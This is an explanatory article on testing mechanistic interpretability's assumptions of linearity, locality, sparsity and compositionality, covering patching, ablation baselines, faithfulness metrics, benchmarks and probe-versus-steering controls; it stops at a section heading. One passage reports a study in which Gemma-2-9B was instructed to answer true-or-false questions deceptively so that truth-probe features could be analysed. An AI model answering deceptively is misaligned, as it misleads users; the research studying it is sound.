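# Testing the core assumptions of mechanistic interpretability: linearity, locality, sparsity and compositionality

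## What the four assumptions say

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. Researchers record activations, the numbers computed inside a trained model, usually a language model. They propose that some of these carry certain information or perform a certain step, then change them to see whether the output changes accordingly. These methods share four assumptions. Linearity means that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Locality means that a behaviour comes from particular parts of the model. Sparsity means that each concept matters on only a few inputs. Compositionality means that complex computations consist of simpler ones. All four are empirical claims, so each may be true of one model or task and false of another.

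### How a transformer produces an output

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. This list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part.

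Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this process that most interpretability work now starts from. No layer overwrites the vector. Each part computes something from it and adds the result back, and the running total at each token position is the **residual stream**. After $\ell$ layers it equals

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

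where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is what the attention part of layer $k$ added and $m_k$ is what its MLP part added. A researcher can therefore pick out one term and ask what it contributed. The terms are not independent causes, though. Layer 10 computes its contribution from everything that layers 1 to 9 have added, so taking out an early term also changes the later ones. Nor does any single coordinate of the stream have a special status: rotate the whole space, rotate the weight matrices to match, and the model behaves exactly as before. This is one reason why researchers look for directions in the stream and not at its individual numbers.

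The attention part of a layer consists of several **attention heads**, which work in parallel and each add their own vector. A head moves information from one token position to another. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head at "cabinet" might bring over information from "keys" that the subject is plural, so that the model continues with "are" and not "is".

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and maps the results back into the stream. The intermediate numbers are called **neurons**, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A simple neuron might stay near zero on most words, switch on at "blue", and make colour-related words more likely.

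An "unembedding" matrix turns the final stream into **logits**, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The difference between two logits determines the relative odds of their tokens. If "are" scores 7 and "is" scores 4, the model gives "are" about $e^3 \approx 20$ times the probability of "is". Even a transformer without any layers can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", using only its embedding and unembedding.

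### Features, superposition and circuits

A **feature** is a property of the input, or of an intermediate result, that researchers think the model represents internally, such as "the subject is plural" or "this text is in French". Early researchers hoped to find one neuron per feature, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no obvious connection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and influences its expression. Because this definition requires influence, researchers running a test need a looser one, in which a feature is a candidate that may or may not have that influence.

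**Superposition** means storing more features than a space has dimensions, along directions that are not all orthogonal. For example, a plane can store three features as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. Projecting the activation onto a feature's arrow gives a reading of 1 when only that feature is present and −0.5 when only one of the others is, so a threshold at zero tells them apart. But when all three are present, the arrows sum to zero, so every reading is zero and no feature is detected. This works only if features seldom occur together, which is why Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include in the hypothesis the condition that each feature activates sparsely.

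Higher-dimensional spaces can hold far more nearly orthogonal directions. Garg and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that the number of features a layer can in principle store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. They also proved that reading every feature back with a linear function is a stronger requirement than storing it linearly. It is less certain whether large language models actually store more features than they have neurons. The usual evidence is polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues point out that these can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons.

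A **circuit** is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. The best-known example continues repeated text. Suppose "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the model has just reached "Harry" again. A head in an early layer has already marked each token with the identity of the token before it. A later "induction head" attends to the token marked "Harry", which is "Potter", and raises the logit of "Potter". Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected if the later head needs the earlier one's output.

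### The list, and what it leaves open

The four assumptions appear together in Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a paper mostly about the mathematics of training. It lists them as follows:

- *Linear representability*: features correspond to meaningful directions in activation space.
- *Locality*: features and circuits sit in particular subsets of the model's components.
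- *Sparsity*: any one feature or circuit is active, or makes a difference to what the model does, on only a few of the inputs.
- *Compositionality*: complex representations and computations arise from simpler, modular ones.

Compositionality can describe how a model computes or how it represents things. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might compute the answer by first finding Texas and then Austin. As for representation, if a model stored "dog bites man" as the plain sum of a dog vector, a bite vector and a man vector, it would store "man bites dog" as the same sum. A model can therefore satisfy linearity for every word and still need something more to record who bit whom. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) examines what structure networks might have beyond a "bag of features" like this sum.

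The literature also uses "sparse" for a circuit with few parts, but having few parts is a matter of locality and is separate from how often something is active. A mechanism of three heads may run on every sentence, while a feature that appears once in 100,000 tokens may be spread over every layer. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, "sparse" refers to the number of dictionary features active per input, which training limits. That number, averaged over inputs, equals the sum of the features' individual frequencies. A dictionary of 16,384 features with 80 active on average thus has a mean frequency of about 0.5%, but 40 of those features could be active on every input without changing the average.

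Simon and colleagues leave open how to test the four assumptions. They ask whether features and circuits can be defined with mathematical precision, and whether such definitions would let researchers formalise and evaluate the assumptions. They also note that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". They hope a theory of training will eventually show where each assumption holds. People who use the methods now cannot wait for that theory, so they have to start from what each assumption would rule out.

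### Strong and weak versions

Each of the four assumptions has a weak and a strong version. Smith (2024) distinguishes the two for linearity in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. In the weak version, networks encode some or many of their features as directions, and in the strong version they encode all or nearly all of them that way.

| Assumption | Strong version | Weak version | A method that depends on it |
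|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | The model encodes every feature as a direction. | It encodes some features as directions. | Steering: add a direction to the activations to bring out a concept. |
| Locality | A small set of components produces each behaviour. | Some behaviours have such a set. | Activation patching: copy one component's activation from another run and see whether the output follows. |
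| Sparsity | Every feature matters on only a small fraction of inputs. | Some features do. | Sparse autoencoders: reward descriptions in which few features are active. |
| Compositionality | Every complex computation breaks down into simpler ones that combine predictably. | Some computations do. | Interchange intervention: swap a supposed intermediate result between two inputs and check the answer against an algorithm. |

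A strong version is easy to refute because it is a universal claim. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shortens the "nearly all" in Smith's strong version to "all", so a single feature with another shape refutes it. The survey lists several, including days of the week, which lie on a circle. Smith's own wording is a little harder to refute, since that would require a count of the features in a model, and nobody has a complete list.

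The weak version, by contrast, can be established by a single success, but no failure can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the failed case was never among the "some". Researchers can also change the definition. Early statements of linearity required each feature to be one-dimensional, and according to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers revised that requirement after counterexamples appeared. Results about one network also don't automatically carry over to newer ones.

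Many successes in support of the weak version do not establish the strong one either. Smith makes this point about linear features, and it matters more because researchers search with linear tools, which mostly find linear features. In practice, people who steer models don't need the strong version, and the weak one doesn't help them. They need to know whether a particular feature at a particular layer is close enough to a direction for the method to work.

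### What a testable claim has to name

Lee and colleagues turn that need into a definition. Fix a model $M$, a location $l$ inside it, a distribution of inputs $D$, and a feature $f$ with true value $y_f(x)$ on input $x$. Fix also a loss $L$ that scores errors and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Then $M$ represents $f$ linearly at $l$ if some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[L(W h_l(x) + b,\; y_f(x))\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

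In words, a linear readout of the activation $h_l(x)$ predicts the feature with an average error within the tolerance over those inputs. They call this the *formation* of a representation. Its *use* is a separate claim, that editing the representation produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

Every item on that list can change the result. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to read a property from a model's activations. In OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello, linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer when the probes classified stones as "mine" or "yours" instead. With a tolerance of 5% errors, the second test passes and the first fails, although both describe the same board in the same network. The choice of inputs also matters: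 GloVe, an older set of word vectors, solved 75% of the problems on one word-analogy test by vector arithmetic, but under 30% on a larger one.

The tolerance needs a baseline too. If a feature is present on 1% of inputs, a readout that always outputs "absent" is wrong on only 1% of them, so it passes a 5% tolerance. If the sparsity assumption holds, most features should be similarly rare.

Lee and colleagues cover only linearity, but the same form extends to the other assumptions. Let $B(x)$ be a behavioural observable, a quantity computed from the model's outputs, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

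A claim of **locality** specifies a set $S$ of components, a maximum size for $S$, and what replaces everything outside it. Write $B_S(x)$ for the observable after that replacement. The claim passes if $\mathbb{E}|B(x) - B_S(x)| \le \varepsilon$. Without a maximum size the claim would be trivial, because the whole model always passes. The claim must also specify the units that count as components. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, heads and layers are not the natural units of a network, since single heads serve several functions and some representations seem to span layers. A behaviour might therefore be spread over many heads but involve only a few components in some other unit.

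A claim of **sparsity** needs two thresholds. Let $\Delta_f B(x)$ be the change in $B(x)$ when feature $f$ is removed. The claim holds if $|\Delta_f B(x)| > \tau$ on at most a fraction $p$ of inputs, where $\tau$ sets how large a change must be to matter and $p$ sets how many inputs count as few. Simon and colleagues' wording could also be read as a claim about activation alone. The two versions can give different results, because a feature may often be active but rarely change the output.

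Under **compositionality**, a rule $g$ predicts the joint effect of changing two parts from their separate effects. The experimenter must choose the rule in advance, because some rule will fit almost any result afterwards. The claim passes if $\mathbb{E}|\Delta_{ij} B - g(\Delta_i B, \Delta_j B)| \le \varepsilon$. The simplest rule is addition. For an answer reached in steps, the prediction comes from an algorithm instead. For example, replacing Texas with California inside the model should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

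A claim's **regime of validity** is the set of settings in which it passes, including the sizes of intervention tried. A strong version says that the claim holds in every setting, and a weak version says that it holds in at least one. The experiments show which settings the regime includes.

### Why the outputs decide

The formation of a linear representation is the only one of these conditions that doesn't involve the model's outputs, so it can't show whether the model relies on the representation. Anything a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A probe can therefore detect information that no later part of the model uses.

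Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trace the point back to amnesic probing, a method that deletes the information a probe reads and then measures how much performance drops. It showed that how well a probe reads a property need not match how much the task depends on it. In their own experiment, they instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations at layer 20 into SAE features and ranked these by how closely each one aligned with a truth probe, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for probe alignment and 1% for random features.

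The gap is partly a product of the selection, since the answer was already known to be sensitive to the features on both lists. When the team ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, with random features still at 1%. So the features that only the probe favoured also affect the answer. The experiment supports a more modest conclusion, that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features drive the answer.

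Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a starker case in Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. In six models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from training step 1,000 onwards. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction to the activations moved the answer score no more than adding random directions did. In four of the remaining five, it moved the score the wrong way.

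Early in training, it is unsurprising that pushing along the probe's direction had no detectable effect, because the models could not yet do the tasks and there was little behaviour to change. The same result is harder to explain at the end of training, when the largest model's own answer scores separated the two classes well (0.909, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The information evidently reached the output, but a single push along the direction from which it could best be read did not show how.

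## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

To test any of the four assumptions, a researcher first chooses what to measure, then which inputs to use, then what value will replace whatever the test removes, and finally which comparisons could count against the claim.

Many examples here come from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. In 2023 Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. Researchers have since studied this circuit more than any other in a language model.

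### The observable

| Observable | What changes it | Where it saturates | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | The preference between two chosen tokens | No limit | Whether one answer rose or the other fell |
| Log-probability | The right answer's standing against all other tokens | Near probability 1 | Whether the right answer rose or its rivals fell |
| Probability | The same | Near 0 and near 1 | Logit changes at either end |
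| KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another) | Any change in the whole output | No upper limit | Whether the change helped or hurt the task |
| Loss | The average negative log-probability of the actual next tokens | On tokens the model already predicts well | Large effects on rare tokens |
| Accuracy | Whether the top answer is right | At 0% and 100% | Any change too small to alter the top answer |
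| Graded free text | A grader's score for a whole answer | At the ends of the grading scale | Which token changed, and the grader's errors |

When these metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most. Apart from a normalisation step, it is a linear function of the residual stream, so a head that writes +1 in favour of "Mary" contributes about 1 whatever the other heads have done. The subtraction also cancels out the effect of a head that promotes names in general. However, a change in either logit can change the difference. In a run where the model wrongly favours "John", any damage that flattens the output lowers the "John" logit and looks like progress towards "Mary", so both logits are worth checking separately.

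Probability is a nonlinear function of the logit difference, so the same contribution to the logit difference can change the probability a lot or hardly at all. With only two candidate tokens, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the first token's probability from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Two independent contributions to the logit difference can also seem to interact when their effects are measured in probability.

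The curve can also hide components. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the model less likely to choose the correct name. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the prompt, restored one head at a time, and counted a head as found if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured probability, they missed one of the two heads. The corruption had already cut the probability of the correct name, "Mary", to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03, and a head had to lower it by 0.027 to be counted. A harsher corruption cut the probability to 0.0005, and then measuring probability revealed neither head, though measuring the logit difference still revealed them.

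What we measure even affects where a behaviour seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts by patching MLP outputs at each token of the subject's name. The last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle ones when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference.

Accuracy is even coarser. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that GPT-2 small favours the right name by 3.5 logits on average, which is odds of about 33 to 1. On a prompt with that margin, a patch that cut it to 0.5 logits would remove 86% of the preference without changing the answer. Accuracy is more useful as a final check on a finished circuit, when the question is often whether the model still gets the answer right.

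Loss suits ordinary text, where no pair of candidate answers stands out, but it averages over every token. If a feature matters on one token in 1,000 and removing it adds 2 to the loss there, the average rises by only 0.002. Some properties, such as politeness, don't depend on any single token, so someone has to grade whole answers. One changed word can alter everything after it, so each prompt needs several samples. The grader shouldn't know which answers came from the altered model, and should score fluency separately because an intervention that produces nonsense will also reduce rudeness.

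### The inputs

A matched pair is two prompts that differ in one respect, and the choice of pair determines what a test can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that handle the language. The test misses parts that both prompts use in the same way. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", a researcher can find the parts that distinguish the two people but not those that make the model name a country.

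Small changes to the prompt pair also affect the result. Three heads in the IOI circuit copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of them when they changed the second "John" to "Mary", but nearly every variant of their method found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that the second prompt largely defines the task. If it contains a random new name, for instance, the test measures how the model ranks the right name above a random one.

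*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score answers), uses ready-made pairs consisting of the preferred and the rejected answer to the same prompt. This is convenient, but the two answers may differ in length, wording and content at once, and then patching cannot separate the effects of these differences.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which parts the behaviour needs, and copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which parts are enough to restore it. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one removes the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

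Natural text covers more of what a model does but gives the experimenter less control. For many behaviours, nobody knows how to write a matched pair. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They first scored each neuron by comparing paired sentences, then by comparing its activation with zero, and reached the same conclusions both times. Their sentences came from templates, however, so this is only partial evidence that comparing with zero works on natural text.

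The model must also be able to do the task. GPT-2 small answers 6% of the benchmark's simple multiple-choice questions correctly, so there is hardly any mechanism to look for.

### The replacement

Removing a component means replacing its activation with another value. The usual options are zero, its average over a reference set, or its activation on another input (resampling). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses a constant tuned to do as little damage as possible.

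**Zero** is an arbitrary baseline for a transformer component's output. A component may write much the same vector on every input, and later layers were trained with that vector present. Setting the component's output to zero can therefore disrupt later components that matter for the task, even if the ablated component doesn't matter for it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

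**The mean** keeps what is constant across the reference set and removes what varies, but it can be a value the model never produces. If a head writes +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, its mean output is near 0, a value it never writes for any sentence.

**A resampled activation** is one that the component produces on a real input, but combining it with activations from a different sentence may create a state that no input would cause. It also brings in information from its original sentence. Putting an activation from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject removes the cue for the right verb and also pushes the model towards the wrong one.

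Some earlier work added random noise to the word embeddings instead of swapping names or subjects. Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise breaks the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name-copying heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Swapping the names kept this pattern but reversed the names' roles, whereas under noise the heads gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise also produced a clear peak in the middle layers, two to five times as high as the peak from swapped subjects.

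The choice of ablation can even determine which circuit is correct. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) studied tiny transformers compiled from a known program, which provides a reference circuit for testing search methods. In one of these models, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. It does not count under resampling, which substitutes the identical positions from another input. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on these models because they used resampling while the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when the reference also assumed resampling.

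### Faithfulness and completeness

Let $\bar B$ be the average observable in the full model and $\bar B_\varnothing$ its average after replacing every component. Let $\bar B_C$ be the average after replacing everything outside the circuit $C$, and $\bar B_{-C}$ the average after replacing only the circuit. In the form that Arora and colleagues use,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\bar B_C - \bar B_\varnothing}{\bar B - \bar B_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\bar B_{-C} - \bar B_\varnothing}{\bar B - \bar B_\varnothing}.$$

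A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, because it means that little of the behaviour remains without the circuit.

In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, and replacing everything lowers it to 0.5. The circuit alone gives 2.5, and the model without the circuit gives 1.0. Faithfulness is then (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, and completeness is (1.0 − 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.2. The two scores add up to 1 here only by coincidence. Both can be high if other components compensate for the missing circuit.

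Now suppose another kind of ablation sets the floor at 1.5 and still leaves the circuit at 2.5. Faithfulness falls to 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67, even though the circuit's output hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's without subtracting the floor, which would give 0.83 in both cases.

Averaging over inputs can hide errors that cancel out. A circuit that recovers 0% of the logit difference on half the inputs and 200% on the other half averages 100% without matching the model on any input. Reporting the average distance from 100%, which is 100 percentage points here, would reveal the mismatch.

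The circuit's score as a percentage of the model's also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%.

### How far the scores move

Miller and colleagues measured how much such choices matter in practice. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then took the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87% recovery, and varied one choice at a time:

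- Replacing individual connections between components, and not whole heads, raised the score substantially.
- Resampling gave lower scores than the mean, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every token position, and not just at those outside the circuit, lowered the score.
- Averaging percentages over prompts gave higher scores than dividing the averages.
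- Prompts with the names in one order scored higher than prompts with the other order, and a larger reference set for the mean also raised the score.

The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100%. The middle half of prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero on those prompts.

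The 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and how it was measured. Two faithfulness scores are comparable only if they use the same ablation, inputs and calculation. Whether the circuit is an illusion is a separate question, which requires a comparison with chance.

### Comparing a circuit with chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

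- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half the inputs.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one that the researchers added at random.

Shi and colleagues applied these three tests to two circuits compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The compiled circuits passed all three tests. Of the two circuits from toy models, an induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and a circuit for comparing years, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about a fifth of the connections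 from the IOI circuit and half from the year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes when the test detects no problem, and a small sample makes problems harder to detect. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so the circuit that recovers 0% on half the inputs and 200% on the rest would pass.

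Easier tests compared each circuit with random ones, and all four discovered circuits did better than chance. The two from GPT-2 small were more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. But when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, knocking out the whole of GPT-2 small did less damage than knocking out either circuit alone. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. So in the formulas above, $\bar B_\varnothing$ need not be the lowest value that an ablation can reach, and completeness can be negative.

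### A common yardstick

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) fixes most of these choices in advance. Mueller and colleagues chose four tasks (IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The benchmark pairs each input with a fixed comparison input, tests every circuit with the same ablation and measures the same logit difference. Final scores come from a private test set, which for IOI has names and objects that do not appear in the public training and test data.

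The benchmark also measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that a method isn't judged by one circuit of arbitrary size. The score is the area between the resulting curve and the line where faithfulness is 1, so 0 is best. Random circuits scored 0.68 to 0.75. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model would also score about 0.75.

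The best method overall estimates each connection's effect from gradients averaged over several steps between the two inputs. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.01 for IOI but 0.22 for the harder science questions. Measuring every connection by exact patching did well on GPT-2 small (0.02) but poorly on the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 (0.49), although it should be better than estimating from gradients. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor score. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effect of removing connections one by one may not predict the effect of removing many together.

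A low score does not show that a tiny circuit is enough, because small circuit sizes make up little of the area. For example, a method whose circuits recover nothing with up to 1% of the connections and everything with 2% or more would score about 0.014.

The benchmark's other half concerns variables inside the model. In 17 + 25, the units add up to more than 9, so a 1 carries over. If a researcher replaces the model's supposed representation of the carry with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best method for Llama 3.1 8B used examples of the expected answers to learn which directions to replace. At the best layer, it succeeded in 65% of cases, compared with 58% for selected plain coordinates of the vector and 55% for selected SAE features. Across the tasks, SAE features were no better than plain coordinates.

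*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Combining the scores of several methods helped, and so did dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. But the gains were uneven. One entry that traces whole paths through the model scored 0.02 for IOI on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen-2.5.

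One team entered the other half, with methods that apply a nonlinear function when learning where a variable is located. Their methods raised the average success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 58% to 70% when the variable was the country a city belongs to. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function can find a variable the model does not have, because the function itself has learned to compute it.

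### What to fix beforehand

That warning is one reason to use an **untrained model** as a control. It has the same architecture but random weights, and the researcher runs the whole procedure on it, including any fitting. If the procedure finds the variable there too, the variable came from the fitting. SAEs need their own random baselines.

**Random directions** are the control for steering and for removing a feature. They should have the same length as the chosen direction and act at the same layer, since any large enough change to the activations changes the output. Xun's probe directions looked unremarkable only when compared with random ones, which had about as much effect.

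**Random sets of equal size** serve the same purpose for circuits. It makes sense to match component types and layers too, because a random set of late heads may affect the output more than a random set of early ones.

**Held-out inputs** guard against selecting neurons that score well only by chance. Arora and colleagues selected neurons using 300 sentence pairs and scored them on 40 others. New names or sentence patterns are a harder test than new inputs from the same template.

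The last thing to choose is a **threshold for failure**, such as the tolerance in the definition of a linear representation. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) allow a proposed explanation to disagree with the network on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. They count the disagreements on test inputs and compute a confidence interval for the true rate. With their method, if there are no disagreements on 40 inputs, the 95% interval still reaches up to 8.8%. Even with no disagreements, a researcher needs at least 72 inputs to support a tolerance of 5%.

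## Testing whether a concept is a direction the model uses

A test of linearity has to check whether a linear function can read the concept (formation) and whether editing the concept changes the output to match (use). For "The keys to the cabinet", linearity would mean that some layer encodes "the subject is plural" as a direction and that later layers use that direction to predict "are" rather than "is".

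### The procedure

1. Collect contrasting inputs, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Record the activation $h$ for each at one layer and one token position, here "cabinet".
2. Fit a direction. One option is the difference of means, $v = \bar h_{\text{plural}} - \bar h_{\text{singular}}$. The other is a linear probe, with weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that make $w^\top h + b$ positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones.
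3. Check that the direction separates the two classes on new nouns and new sentence patterns, and compare the result with a control task.
4. Steer by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, for several strengths $\alpha$ of both signs.
5. Erase by setting the component of $h$ along the direction to its average value, leaving the rest of $h$ alone.
6. After steering and after erasing, measure the intended change in the output and the unintended ones.

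If the concept is a direction, the differences within the pairs should all point roughly the same way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, checked this on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable on sets where the differences pointed in more similar directions, and on sets where the two classes overlapped less along the steering vector. Both checks take little compute and can be run before steering the model.

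*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A feature is weakly decodable if a probe for it works on held-out inputs from the training distribution. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, tracks the feature when the experimenter changes the part of the input that determines it. Suppose a probe is trained to detect plural subjects on sentences where most plural subjects are objects and most singular ones are people. The probe could pass the weak test by detecting objects, but it would then fail the strong test, because changing only "key" to "keys" leaves the subject an object.

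A control task trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, one assigned to each word. If the probe learns these about as well as the real labels, it has enough capacity to memorise, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that the model represents the concept.

Random directions, used as a control in steering experiments, can have sizeable effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering an OLMo model with a random direction lowered the rate of "social" events in its stories by 6.6 percentage points. Relative to that control, the probe's direction raised the rate by 23.7 points and its reverse lowered it by 17.8. Relative to unsteered stories, the changes were about +17 and −24 points, so the choice of baseline determines which of the two appears to have the larger effect. The experiment used only one random direction, so it could not show how much the effect varies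 from one random direction to another.

Another useful control is a probe trained on shuffled labels, since it is fitted in the same way as the real one. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared this control with a random direction, a real probe and two kinds of mean difference in Llama 3.1 70B, all scaled to equal length. The real probe separated the two classes perfectly, but how well a direction separated them poorly predicted how well it steered the model.

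Success has to be measured from the model's output, because adding a positive multiple of a probe's own weights to an activation always raises the probe's reading, since $w^\top(h + \alpha w) = w^\top h + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$. *RAPTOR* (2026) chooses $\alpha$ to push the probe's probability to about 0.9999 or 0.0001 and nearly always reaches that target, though some settings need an $\alpha$ of up to 249, compared with medians of about 4 to 12. Reaching the target doesn't guarantee good text, so a language model also grades the output without knowing which condition produced it.

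In the plural example, a good direction should also shift the model from "was" to "were", but leave its choice between present and past tense alone. A direction that raises only the probability of "are" promotes a word rather than the concept. To check for wider side effects, the researcher can use KL divergence to measure how much the output changes on unrelated prompts. Steering often stops working at large strengths, so results at small strengths are a poor guide to what happens at large ones.

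### What each result supports

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe works on held-out inputs of the same kind. | Something that goes with the concept is linearly readable. | The probe may be reading a correlated property. |
| The same probe follows when only the concept changes. | The concept itself is linearly readable. | Later layers may ignore it. |
| Steering moves the output further than random directions do. | The direction can influence the output. | The model may normally rely on something else. |
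| Erasing removes the behaviour on ordinary inputs, and erasing random directions doesn't. | The model uses information along that direction. | Another feature may share the direction. |
| Erasing changes nothing. | The behaviour doesn't need that direction. | Another copy of the information may take over. |

Steering shows what effects a direction can have, but it can push the activations into a state that no input would cause. Erasing complements it by showing whether the model relies on the direction when processing ordinary inputs. If both have the expected effect and the controls do not, there is a good case that the model uses the direction.

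The gap Xun found in Pythia between reading a concept and steering with it also appears in other models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) collects several cases. In a benchmark on Gemma-2, differences of means detected concepts best, but asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any method that changed its activations. In another study, on agents that call software tools, a probe scored 0.99 out of 1 at separating the classes, but the model still failed to act.

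### The wrong labels can make a linear feature look nonlinear

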